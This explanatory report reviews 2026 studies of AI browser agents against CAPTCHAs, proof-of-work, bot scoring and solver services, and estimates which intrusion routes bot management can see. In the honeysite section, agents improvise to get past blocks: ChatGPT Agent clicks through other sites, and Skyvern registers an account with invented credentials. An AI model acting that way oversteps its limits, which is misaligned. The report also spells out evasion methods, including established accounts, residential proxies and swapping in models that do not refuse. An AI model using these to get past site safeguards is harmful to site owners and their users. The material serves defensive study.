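Across all 20 CAPTCHA types, people solved 94.1 percent, Gemini 69.2 percent, Claude 55.6 percent and GPT-5.4 49.4 percent. The human figure comes from just two people. Stronger models have come out since, so the remaining gaps may already be smaller.

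The two CAPTCHA types that models score lowest on are also difficult for people. If a site showed two dice puzzles in a row, the best commercial model would pass both about 5 percent of the time, but only 69 percent of people would pass both. Adding more puzzles doesn't help distinguish people from models when their scores are nearly equal, as on a grid of nine photos, where people scored 65.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0 percent.

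Most sites allow more than one try, which can also help attackers. A program that solves 40 percent of puzzles has a 78 percent chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. To keep out such a program, a site would have to limit retries strictly, which would also lock out people who made a mistake.

*HLL*, by Song, Su and colleagues (2026), reports the highest scores of these benchmarks, but it uses a different set of puzzles. The ten types include distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and icon sequences. On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0 percent of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8, GPT-5.4 70.0, Grok-4 58.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 35.4. GLM-5V, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-Max solved about 20 percent or fewer. Clicking icons in order was again a weak point, and the best score was 55.5 percent.

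Surrounding the puzzle with an ordinary web page and decoy buttons lowered Opus 4.6's average to 79.2 percent. Making five of the puzzle types harder, with stricter tolerances or more similar-looking options, had a larger effect, lowering its success rate on those types from nearly 98 percent to 62 percent. The benchmark has no human scores, so it is unclear how many people the harder versions would have stopped.

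### A correct answer is not the same as admission

All these benchmarks ran on the researchers' own pages or on stored images. Wang and colleagues only compared each answer with the correct one. They argue that their results set an upper limit for web agents, because a tool for controlling a mouse cannot help a model that has misread the puzzle.

That argument holds for the puzzle but not for getting into a website. When a person completes a reCAPTCHA, the browser receives a token, a short piece of data that the website's server sends to Google to check. Google bases its decision on both the answer and the visitor's behavior before, during and after the test. A model can therefore give the right answer and still fail because its browser looks automated. It can also get in without solving anything, as happened in about 80 percent of the sessions in the university study.

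Song and colleagues tried to reproduce part of this by checking how an agent reached its answer. For a slider, the agent had to drag continuously rather than jump suddenly. For a sequence of icons, its clicks could not all land at the same distance and angle from the icons' centers. On the eight CAPTCHA types with such checks, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0 to 23.8 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71.3 to 45.0 percent.

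Those drops suggest that checking behavior works better than making the puzzle harder, but the individual figures are noisy. The checks can only turn successes into failures, yet GPT-5.4 restored scrambled images more often with them (50 percent) than without them (37 percent). Some failures may also come from the software that moves the mouse for the model, which a determined attacker could replace. Nobody measured how many people would fail the same checks, so a site owner can't tell how many visitors the site would lose by using them.

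### The market in solved CAPTCHAs

A passed CAPTCHA shows that somebody solved the puzzle, but not necessarily the visitor. Solver services accept the details of a challenge from a customer and return an answer or a valid token for a fee.

CAPTCHA-solving services began by paying people, often very little, to solve CAPTCHAs all day. Many now combine human workers with software. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found AI-based solvers rivaling human workers at the major services. The seven services it examined charged between 10 cents and $5 for a thousand solves, depending on the service and the type of challenge, and the most popular had about 1.2 million users a month. Estimates of the whole market's yearly revenue range from $4.8 million to $128 million.

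The prices help explain the shift to software. At 10 seconds per image grid, one person needs almost three hours to solve a thousand. If the service charges a dollar for those thousand grids and pays the worker all of it, the worker earns about 35 cents an hour.

Wang and colleagues cite higher prices for human solving, $5 to $20 per thousand, with an accuracy of 80 to 90 percent. They estimated that using GPT-5 directly cost less than 10 cents per success for the puzzles it solved reliably, and 10 to 100 times as much for the hard ones. Even at one cent per success, a thousand would cost $10, so an attacker who needed CAPTCHAs solved in bulk would probably have done better to use a specialized service, though the difference matters little for an AI agent that meets a single puzzle.

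A CAPTCHA therefore works less like a wall and more like a small toll, and its effect depends on what the attacker earns per visit. Suppose a solver charges $2 per thousand:

- A spammer who posts a million comments pays $2,000. If each comment earns less than a fifth of a cent, the CAPTCHA makes the spam unprofitable.
- A thief who tries a million stolen passwords also pays $2,000. If one in a thousand works, each hijacked account costs $2, which is cheap if the accounts hold money or stored card numbers.
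- An intruder who already has one employee's password pays a fifth of a cent.

CAPTCHAs still protect pages where each automated visit is worth almost nothing. They offer hardly any protection where a single successful login is valuable.

### Making the visitor's computer pay

Proof-of-work charges a different kind of toll, which the visitor's computer pays by doing a calculation. Anubis, a free program that many open-source software projects use against scrapers, works like this:

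1. The server sends the browser a random string of characters.
2. The browser adds a number to the string and computes a hash of the two together.
3. If the hash does not start with enough zeros, the browser tries another number.
4. Once it finds a number that works, the browser sends it to the server, which can check it with a single calculation.

The browser has to guess because there is no known shortcut. Each digit of the hash can take 16 values, so finding *d* leading zeros takes 16ᵈ tries on average, or 65,536 for four zeros.

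To estimate the cost, suppose that an attacker rents processor cores for 5 cents an hour, that each core makes a million tries a second, and that an old phone makes 100,000.

| Leading zeros | Attacker's time for one visit | Attacker's cost for a million visits | Wait on the old phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 seconds | $0.91 | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 | 1 second | $15 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 17 seconds | $233 | almost 3 minutes |

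With four zeros, one visit costs the attacker about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Even with six, a million visits cost less than $250, compared with $1,000 for a solver service charging a dollar per thousand, but a person with an old phone would give up before the check finished. Real speeds vary, but attackers can always choose fast hardware, an option ordinary visitors often don't have.

Anubis gives a browser a cookie after a successful calculation so that it doesn't have to repeat the work on every page. A scraper can keep the cookie too, which further reduces the computation needed per page.

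Proof-of-work stops simple scripts that cannot run the calculation, and it slows down carelessly written scrapers that have to repeat it on every page. But it does not distinguish people from software, and it barely delays an intruder's program that needs to send only one request.

### Scoring the session instead

In a non-interactive challenge, a script from an outside provider collects the kind of evidence used in a bot score, usually without showing the visitor a puzzle. The provider then sends its verdict to the website's server.

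Google's reCAPTCHA v3 returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where higher scores mean the visitor is more likely to be a person. The default threshold is 0.5. Because v3 never shows a puzzle, the site owner has to decide how to handle visitors who score below the threshold, for example by refusing them or asking for a code sent by email. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs checks on the browser and either shows a checkbox or stays invisible.

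Ousat and colleagues checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four widely used CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Of these sites, 67 percent used reCAPTCHA v3, 25 percent the older reCAPTCHA v2, 5 percent Turnstile and 3 percent hCaptcha. The true number must be higher, since many sites place the check only on login or checkout pages.

Site owners like these checks because they don't drive customers away. They also make solver services less useful, since there is no picture to send to a worker, and the services do much worse against reCAPTCHA v3 than against puzzles. But Ousat and colleagues point out a weakness that better scoring may not remove. To let ordinary people through without effort, the provider has to trust things they have, such as a normal browser with a history and an established account, and an attacker can get those too.

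## How do AI browser agents fare against live defenses?

Two research teams tested web agents in 2026 against live services, which check the browser and session as well as the puzzle answer. Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to honeysites with nine defenses, and two of the agents got past all nine. Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 rejected agents unless their browser had an established Google account. Both teams tested free or standard products on their own sites. Later tests on other people's websites cover some of the stricter commercial defenses, but the best of those results come from a company that sells browsers for agents.

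### Nine defenses on identical sites

Fayolle and colleagues put nearly the same page on ten sites. It showed a clock and a form for publishing a short post. One site had no defense, and seven had one each:

- a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away
- a filter on the software name in the headers
- reCAPTCHA v3
- a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo
- the proof-of-work program Anubis
- Cloudflare's Turnstile
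- Cloudflare's free bot screening, with its Block AI Bots setting switched on

The last two sites combined several of these defenses. To succeed, an agent had to submit the form with a code that the page generated anew for each visit. This prevented agents from passing by reading a stored copy of the page or falsely reporting success.

The researchers started 1,449 visits between January 28 and February 24, 2026. Web agents made 1,079 of them, scripts and automation frameworks made 330, and the researchers made 40 themselves. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' own machines. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in their makers' clouds, and Browser Use ran both on the researchers' machines and in its maker's cloud.

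Every agent got past robots.txt, the header filter and Anubis. The other four defenses gave mixed results:

| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo CAPTCHA | Turnstile | Cloudflare's free screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Opus 4.5) | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
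| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Browser Use, local or cloud | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | Failed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Skyvern | Failed | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" mode | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

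Combining defenses added little. One site combined robots.txt, the header filter, Prosopo and Anubis, and it admitted exactly the agents that could pass Prosopo alone. The other combined robots.txt, the header filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free screening. It admitted the agents that had passed both Cloudflare products separately, except Browser Use's cloud version with one of its two models.

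The results show only whether an agent ever got in, not how often. ChatGPT Agent made 65 visits across ten sites, or six or seven per site, so a pass could reflect a single lucky attempt. The researchers also counted as blocked the 20 times Claude for Chrome cited its safety guidelines and declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA. An attacker could avoid these refusals by switching to a model without that restriction.

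The researchers also tried a prompt that allowed agents to use outside solvers and bypass techniques, but it did not improve the overall success rate. Some agents improvised when they were stuck, without success. ChatGPT Agent, when blocked by Turnstile, sometimes went to the other honeysites and clicked buttons there, as if a weaker site could provide access to the protected one. Skyvern tried to open a Prosopo account with invented credentials.

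Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode. The stealth settings changed the browser's reported identity and added false referring pages, which produced contradictions of the kind that *FP-Inconsistent* turned into detection rules.

### How much the address mattered

The cloud agents provide the study's best evidence on IP reputation, because they reached the honeysites from very different addresses. Fayolle and colleagues looked up each address in a commercial reputation database:

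| Cloud agent | Networks used | Hosting addresses | Addresses flagged for abuse | reCAPTCHA v3 | Cloudflare's free screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 35 | 2% | 2% | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | 3 | 98% | 98% | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% | 14% | Passed | Passed |
| Skyvern | 34 | 1% | 0% | Failed | Passed |

Browser Use's ordinary cloud version used residential proxies in the United States. Its stealth mode connected directly from datacenters, which surprised the researchers, who could not tell whether this was a mistake. The ordinary version passed two checks that stealth mode failed, even when both used the same language model, Sonnet 4.5.

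This suggests that the address made the difference, but a stealth mode is also meant to alter the browser, so Google and Cloudflare may have reacted to a changed fingerprint. That is less likely because both versions used the same two TLS fingerprints in almost the same proportions, and a classifier trained on browser fingerprints confused the two versions with each other. The address is the likelier explanation, but the test did not isolate it, and the researchers did not record everything a commercial service might examine, such as how the graphics chip draws an image or how the visitor moves the mouse.

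The results for the other two agents show that a residential IP address was neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. Skyvern came almost entirely from residential addresses and still failed reCAPTCHA v3. ChatGPT Agent came mostly from datacenter addresses and passed both checks. However, it connected through Cloudflare's network and signed its requests, so Cloudflare could recognize it in ways that would not work for an anonymous attacker on a rented server. That does not obviously explain why Google's reCAPTCHA admitted it too.

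The addresses' past behavior might explain it. The database had flagged 98 percent of the addresses used by Browser Use's stealth mode for abuse, but only 14 percent of ChatGPT Agent's. If the services reacted to a history of abuse rather than to datacenter addresses in general, an attacker with a newly rented server and a clean address could do better than Browser Use's stealth mode did. Two products are too few to establish which of these the services reacted to.

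One result does not fit the researchers' conclusion that Cloudflare's free screening blocks only known datacenters. Crawl4AI's ordinary mode ran on the researchers' own machines but still failed at the site with the free screening. That site also had Block AI Bots switched on, so Cloudflare may have recognized the tool in some other way.

### A classifier with very few people in it

An agent that gets past a site's defenses may still be recognizable. Fayolle and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to identify whether a visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. They trained it on 80 percent of 1,370 visits, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process ten times with different random splits.

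| Evidence available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.596 |
| TLS fingerprint | 0.454 |
| Both of these | 0.806 |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.931 |
| All three | 0.993 |

The low figures for IP address and TLS come mainly from the agents that ran locally. They shared the researchers' internet connections, so the classifier could not tell them apart by IP address. Most also ran on ordinary Chrome or its open-source base, so their TLS fingerprints often matched those of a person using Chrome. Cloud agents were easier to identify. The classifier recognized ChatGPT Agent from its TLS fingerprint alone, because no other tool in the study shared it.

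An accuracy of 0.993 is very weak evidence that false positives are rare. The researchers made at most 40 of the visits in the data by hand, so each test included only about eight. Even if the classifier got all eight right, it could still misclassify as many as 31 percent of people (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). That calculation assumes the visits were independent, but they weren't, because they all came from the same two Linux machines.

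The classifier may also have learned to recognize particular computers. Skyvern's browser reported 32 processor cores, and ChatGPT Agent's reported 13 cores and an unusual screen size. These details describe the servers the two companies happened to use that month. If Skyvern moved to different servers, the core count would no longer identify it, and the classifier might mistake a person with a 32-core workstation for Skyvern.

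Wang and colleagues found that their FP-Agent classifier performed much worse on an unfamiliar task when it used only typing, scrolling and mouse behavior. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed detections and false alarms, dropped from 0.999 on the kinds of task it had been trained on to between 0.63 and 0.80 on the new one. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score on the new task to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents ran on the same machines in training and testing, so this improvement might not occur with unfamiliar computers.

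Fayolle and colleagues also applied their classifier to four months of uninvited traffic to the honeysites and found no clear match with any agent they had studied. Most of the visitors were plain scripts, search crawlers and security scanners that did not run JavaScript.

### Solver services on live pages

The study by Ousat and colleagues covers getting past a challenge either by paying a solver service or by using a web agent. The researchers built seven login pages with different versions of hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile. They then ran 100 trials of each of seven commercial solver services on every type of challenge it supported. Rather than rely on the services' own claims, they checked every returned token with Google, Cloudflare or hCaptcha.

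| Challenge | Services that support it | Tokens accepted | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, with or without a checkbox | 7 | 100% | about 50 seconds |
| Turnstile, visible or invisible | 6 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3, score above 0.5 | 7 | 0–63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

Some services returned tokens in about four seconds, which suggests they used software. Others took more than a minute, which suggests they used human workers or real browsers. Customers use both kinds in the same way and don't need to know how a service gets its tokens.

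Three of the seven services returned reCAPTCHA v3 tokens promptly but never got a score above the threshold. Ousat and colleagues think this is because the score describes the session in which the token was created, and a session on a solver's own machines has little history for Google to trust. Turnstile usually has no puzzle either, yet all six services that supported it succeeded every time, so the lack of a puzzle cannot be the whole reason.

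### An account with a history

Ousat and colleagues tested eight agents. They ran six of them unmodified, giving each 20 attempts at each login page. Manus failed every attempt. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, refused to fill in the login forms on safety grounds. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern often passed the visible CAPTCHAs, probably because their makers built in dedicated solving software. Other agents found the puzzle but could not complete it, and no agent could solve certain hard hCaptcha puzzles.

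Only one agent consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. This was NanoBrowser, an extension that runs inside a person's ordinary Chrome browser, which in this case was signed in to a Google account. To find out whether the browser or the agent made the difference, the researchers took four agents that they could run themselves and tried each with four browsers:

- the automated browser that came with the agent
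- genuine Chrome in a private window
- genuine Chrome signed in to a new Google account
- genuine Chrome with a long-used profile and an established account

With the first three, reCAPTCHA v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1 and rejected it in all 20 attempts. With the established profile, each agent scored from 0.7 to 1.0 and got in 18 to 20 times. The few failures happened because agents did not finish the login, not because their scores were low.

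Accounts did not seem to affect Turnstile's decisions. It admitted one agent with all four browsers and another with none. The remaining two failed with their own automated browsers but passed with any genuine copy of Chrome. Ousat and colleagues attribute these differences to how each agent passes clicks and typing to the browser. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 admitted only two of the four agents, and only with the established profile. Ousat and colleagues write at one point that it admitted all four, but their results contradict this.

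With only 20 attempts, an agent that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 14 percent, but chance can hardly explain a jump from 0 to at least 18 successes. A more serious limitation is that the researchers seem to have compared one established account with one new one, so repeating the test did not broaden the comparison. The established profile also had older cookies, a browsing history and months or years of ordinary use, and the study does not show which of these raised the score.

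The researchers also did not compare datacenter addresses with home addresses, so their results don't show whether an established account would get the same high score from a newly rented server.

The choice of language model had no visible effect on the score. In a further 800 attempts with the established profile, the researchers tried each of four models with each of two agents. Login completion rates ranged from 55 to 99 percent across the combinations, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. GPT-4o-mini, a small, already old model, completed 98 or 99 percent of its attempts, depending on the agent. Newer models may well solve the puzzles that stopped agents in these studies, but a better model would not by itself give the browser a trusted history.

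### What the check costs an attacker

Ousat and colleagues argue that a defense of this kind protects a website only if it makes each automated visit more expensive. A solver service charges for every attempt. Earlier researchers trained software to imitate human mouse movements well enough to pass reCAPTCHA v3, but this took a lot of data and computing. An established account, by contrast, has only a one-time cost because the attacker can reuse it.

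An account that costs *A* dollars and lasts for *n* attempts adds *A*/*n* dollars to each attempt. At an illustrative price of $20, an account that lasts for 10,000 attempts adds a fifth of a cent to each. The site owner can't solve the problem by requiring a higher score, because the agents in the tests scored about as well as real users.

The argument assumes that the account keeps its value. Ousat and colleagues reused theirs for hundreds of logins without a visible penalty, but only on their own test pages. Ten thousand logins to other people's accounts at a bank would give Google a much clearer pattern to detect. Agents are also slow. Even the fastest combination averaged 56 seconds per attempt, so a million logins would take one browser about 21 months. One browser and one account are enough for an intruder with a single stolen password, but a thief with a large list would need many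 browsers and perhaps many accounts.

The paper recommends making trust harder to transfer. A service could require attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically that it is a genuine, unmodified phone or computer, so that an attacker can't simply move a trusted account to another machine. The service could also look for signs that a program is operating the account. Attestation alone would not stop an agent running on a genuine device, and it could shut out people with old or unusual devices.

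Ousat and colleagues also advise site owners to treat a solved challenge as weak evidence that a visitor is human. The server should accept each token only for the request it was issued for, so that nobody can reuse it, and owners should watch for traffic from solver services. A challenge that few of these services support gives some extra protection; only two of the seven offered to solve hCaptcha.

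### Where the two studies disagree

The studies give conflicting results for reCAPTCHA v3. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Browser Use passed it without an established account, and so did the plain automation frameworks Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, Browser Use scored 0.1 out of 1 with every browser without an established account.

The age of the sites may be part of the reason. Ousat and colleagues kept their pages online, with regular human visitors, for more than eight months before the final tests, because reCAPTCHA v3 uses past traffic to judge new visitors. The honeysites of Fayolle and colleagues seem to have been only weeks old, so Google probably had little past traffic to compare the agents with. The local agents in that study also used university connections with a good reputation. A site owner can't assume that reCAPTCHA v3 will be as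 strict as it was in either study.

The two studies' results for Turnstile are more consistent. Browser Use passed it in both studies, and so did Skyvern's cloud version when it could click a visible checkbox. In both studies, visible puzzles stopped many agents that had no dedicated solving software.

Neither study tested Akamai, DataDome or Cloudflare's paid Bot Management, and the test sites held nothing worth stealing. Most websites may not have even the defenses that were tested on their front pages. About nine in ten of those that Ousat and colleagues surveyed loaded none of the four CAPTCHA services. The survey checked only which scripts each page loaded, so it could not show whether the remaining sites acted on the scores they received.

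### Later tests on other people's websites

Browser Use's maker, which sells cloud browsers to companies that run agents, tested cloud browsers on 71 well-known commercial websites that had often blocked its customers' agents (Mato, *We Stealth Benchmarked Every Major Cloud Browser Provider*). The sites included 23 behind Cloudflare, 18 behind PerimeterX, 13 behind DataDome and 8 behind Akamai. On each site, the agent had to run a search, open a page and read a link, without logging in. A language model then judged only whether the site had blocked the agent.

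The company chose the sites and its own product came first, at 81 percent against 40 to 77 percent for competitors, so the ranking deserves little weight. Its control runs are more useful. From a datacenter address, a standard headless browser got through on 2 percent of tasks, while the same kind of browser with a visible window got through on 50 percent. Even sites known for blocking agents often did not refuse a visitor just for having a datacenter address.

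The benchmark has since grown to 80 tasks, and *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) lists its results by defense. The visible browser got through on 68 percent of attempts at sites protected by DataDome, 54 percent at those protected by Cloudflare, 28 percent at those protected by PerimeterX and none at those protected by Akamai. Its overall score was again 50 percent, so these results are probably from Mato's datacenter runs. Only six of the tasks involved Akamai, but the result suggests that the two academic studies left out one of the stricter defenses.

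Nilforushan and colleagues built an agent to evade detection and ran it through residential proxies. It reached 71 of the 80 pages, including all those behind Akamai and DataDome, and FP-Agent's published detector classified the agent's sessions as human. The researchers ran this test months after the company's, with a different browser and IP address, so the improvement cannot be credited to either the browser or the address. Browser Use now advertises a 90.5 percent success rate on 100 protected sites, which it says it chose itself.

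Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Beyond the Landing Page*, using 2,000 popular websites instead of only the most heavily protected ones. They sent two agents to each site, once through residential proxies and once without, and asked them to visit ten pages. One agent opened an average of 6.6 pages per site with proxies and 6.4 without, and the other opened 3.1 and 2.9. If many sites had refused the agents because of their IP addresses, proxies should have made a larger difference.

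This is only indirect evidence, because the averages include pages the sites refused to show, and the two sets of runs took place weeks apart. A run without a proxy also doesn't necessarily come from a datacenter. An agent on a university network, for example, would already have an IP address with a good reputation.

Sakib and colleagues also found that websites refused browsers controlled by an ordinary automation framework more often on later pages than on the front page. Most of that increase disappeared when the browsers used a framework designed to resist detection. Gundelach and colleagues tested only front pages, so they may have underestimated how often sites refuse browsers controlled by an ordinary framework.

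Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots did little in the one test that targeted them directly. Wang and colleagues switched on both controls and tested seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's public list of bots that identify themselves. It also blocked some requests from OpenAI's servers, but ChatGPT Agent still finished its tasks, even though it ran in the cloud.

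According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements by default, if the website's domain is new to the network. If the network still recognizes agents mostly because they identify themselves, as seems to have been the case with Manus, this rule will mainly stop agents whose developers openly identify them as agents.

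## Which routes into an organization are screened at all?

The tests of web agents took place on websites, where a defender can examine the visitor's browser and set a puzzle. But breach data for 2025 suggest that roughly half to two thirds of intrusions began on routes that bot management does not screen, such as VPN gateways and employees' inboxes. Many of the others hit web servers that probably had no bot management either.

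### Seven routes compared

| Route | Bot scores or CAPTCHAs? | Filtering by IP address? | What usually stands there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and login forms | Yes, if the owner adds them | Yes | Passwords, sometimes a second login step, rules against known attack patterns |
| APIs | Bot scores sometimes, CAPTCHAs hardly ever | Yes, especially if only known partners connect | Keys or tokens, rate limits |
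| VPN gateways and firewalls | Rarely | Yes | Passwords, a second login step, security updates |
| SSH and remote desktop | No | Yes | Passwords or keys, lists of permitted addresses |
| Cloud control interfaces | Only if the cloud provider adds them | Yes, if the customer sets a rule | Passwords or access keys, a second login step |
| Phishing | No | Only for the server that sends the email | Spam filters, staff training |
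| Compromised software packages | No | Hardly, since the download comes from a trusted site | Fixed package versions, code scanning |

Much of this table is inference from how the systems work, because nearly all measurements of bot screening cover websites.

### Websites and APIs

A reverse proxy can screen any server that uses HTTP, including one that runs a company's accounting software. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that the most exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which all run on web servers. Attackers used these flaws before the makers had released a fix, and without needing an account.

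A rule against known attack patterns may miss an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported yet. A bot check doesn't depend on knowing the flaw, so it could stop a script that sends such an exploit if the proxy holds the request until the check finishes. This is probably the strongest argument for bot management as a defense against intruders, but it requires the owner to protect an internal business system as carefully as a shop's checkout page.

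APIs are meant to be used by programs, so a CAPTCHA would lock out the intended users. The owner can still limit the request rate or look for unusual behavior, but a stolen token makes an attacker look like a legitimate partner. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes a campaign in which attackers obtained the tokens that connected a sales application, Salesloft Drift, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy the customers' data. Accepting each token only from the application's own servers might have stopped them.

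### VPN gateways, SSH and remote desktop

Many VPN gateways have a browser login page that could show a CAPTCHA. But the gateway is usually directly on the internet, with no reverse proxy in front of it, and employees often connect through a dedicated program that can't display a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA on the login form also wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the code that handles requests before login. An IP address rule works against both stolen passwords and exploits because the gateway can refuse the connection outright.

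Initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others, often sell these logins. Verizon found that 44 percent of 876 broker offers over four years were for VPN access, followed closely by remote desktop. Ordinary accounts typically cost about $700 and administrator accounts about $1,300. A buyer doesn't need to scan the network or guess passwords, so the victim may see only one successful login, perhaps from a home IP address in the right country.

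SSH and remote desktop can't display a challenge, but owners can filter by address or remove the service from the public internet. Cloudflare's *Restrict external connections* describes a tunnel for this purpose. The server opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare and needs no public address, so a scanner finds nothing to connect to.

### Cloud accounts

Companies manage rented servers and storage through a website or an API run by the cloud provider. The provider controls the login page, so its customers can't put their own bot management there. Customers can require multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password, and they can often restrict logins to certain IP addresses.

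In one dataset that Verizon examined, 37 percent of organizations had at least one administrator account without multi-factor authentication at a cloud infrastructure provider. An AI agent with the password to such an account would face only whatever checks the provider itself runs.

According to Mandiant figures reported by the news site SecurityWeek, 23 percent of cloud intrusions began with voice phishing, 17 percent with compromised third parties, 16 percent with stolen credentials, 15 percent with email phishing and 14 percent with insiders. Only 6 percent began with exploits. Most of these attackers therefore started with a person or a supplier, though many must then have logged in to a web page or used an API.

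### Phishing and compromised packages

When a phishing email arrives, the recipient's mail server can check the sending server against a blocklist, which is a form of IP reputation, but a phone call goes through no such check. If the victim reveals a password, the attacker still has to log in somewhere, and a bot check on that login page could stop a program from doing so. If the victim installs malware instead, the infected computer makes the next connection from inside the network.

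CAPTCHAs can help the attacker. In a technique called ClickFix, a malicious page imitates a CAPTCHA and persuades the visitor to run a command that installs malware. According to Verizon, ClickFix made up 2.7 percent of the attacks blocked in the browser in one dataset. The trick presumably works because people are used to following odd instructions to prove that they are human.

When a software package is compromised, victims download the malicious code themselves. Developers build programs from packages in public collections such as npm, and their tools often install updates automatically. Web Almanac's *Security* cites reports that one attack, Shai-Hulud 2.0, compromised over 1,000 npm packages and infected more than 27,000 repositories on GitHub, where developers store code. Screening visitors to the victims' websites would not have stopped this attack. A firewall that restricts outgoing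 connections might still catch the malware when it tries to send out stolen data.

### How much initial access could bot management see?

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, drawn from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025, counting only those in which it could identify the way in. The two agree on exploits but differ on most other routes:

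| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant | Assumed share that bot management can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 44% |
| Phishing by email or similar message | 16% | 6% | 100% |
| Deception in a live conversation, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% | 100% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | – | 10% | 100% |
| Malicious or hacked website visited by an employee | – | 8% | 100% |
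| Insider | – | 6% | 100% |
| Compromised third party | – | 5% | 100% |
| Everything else | 34% | 13% | Left out |

The assumption for exploits comes from Verizon's previous report, in which edge devices and VPNs made up 22 percent of exploit targets, according to SecurityWeek. The estimate assumes that every other exploit targeted a web server and that a proxy could have screened it, which favors bot management. For credentials, the estimate uses the 44 percent VPN share from the brokers' offers and leaves out remote desktop, which also favors bot management.

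On these assumptions, bot management could not have seen 34.5 of the 66 percentage points that Verizon's four categories cover, or 52 percent. For Mandiant, the result is 57 of 87 points, or 66 percent. Other assumptions change the estimate considerably:

| Assumption | Unseen, Verizon | Unseen, Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 52% | 66% |
| Half of all exploits hit edge devices | 65% | 76% |
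| Half of all phishing and live deception leads to a web login that a proxy could screen | 36% | 56% |

The mix of routes also varies by victim and over time. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) attributes to phishing over a third of that quarter's cases in which the way in could be determined. Phishing alone thus had a larger share than phishing and live deception did in Verizon's and Mandiant's data.

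Verizon also reports that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, but its count includes breaches through flaws in a vendor's product, such as an exploit against a company's own SharePoint server. The 48 percent is therefore not the share of intrusions that came in through a supplier, and it doesn't contradict Mandiant's 5 percent.

These figures mostly describe human attackers. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The closest evidence on attackers who used AI is data Anthropic gave Verizon on 793 malicious users of its models. Of the initial access methods for which they used AI, 44 percent were phishing and 32 percent were exploiting flaws. These were uses of a model, not completed intrusions, but they don't suggest a shift toward the routes that bot management covers.

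### How many websites have these defenses?

The estimate so far shows where organizations could use bot management. Their actual use of it is harder to measure, and the available counts differ on which products are common.

Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, detected CAPTCHAs on 22.5 percent of websites. It found dedicated anti-bot tools on 45 percent of the sites with CAPTCHAs and 11 percent of the others, which works out to about 19 percent of all sites. CAPTCHAs were less common on banking (10 percent) and government (8 percent) sites. Zyte thinks banks have replaced visible tests with invisible ones.

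Zyte found CAPTCHAs on 22.5 percent of sites overall, but on a higher share in every size band it lists, from 33.2 percent of the smallest sites to 23.1 percent of the largest. The overall figure is presumably lower because it includes many sites with no traffic estimate.

*The State of Web Vitals* (2026) lists 51,242 detections of bot-detection products in a sample of 189,915 sites, so at most 27 percent of the sites had a detected product. Google's reCAPTCHA accounts for 49,427 of the detections. Akamai Bot Manager, DataDome and Imperva's product together appear only 454 times, and Cloudflare's Turnstile appears 386 times. In Zyte's data, however, Turnstile makes up 39 percent of CAPTCHAs. Zyte's crawler may have triggered Turnstile challenges that ordinary visitors never see and that a count of scripts on normal pages would miss.

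Surveys of landing pages, such as the one by Ousat and colleagues, miss checks that appear only at login or checkout. They can also miss a service that scores requests on its own servers, because it may leave no visible trace unless it blocks the visitor. Some sites show a check only after suspicious behavior, and 83 percent of Zyte's hCaptcha detections came only after a burst of six requests.

Use of challenges is growing. Cloudflare reported 2.14 billion a day in 2023, 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025, and the number has since reached 7.6 billion. The increase may reflect more bots as well as more protected sites.

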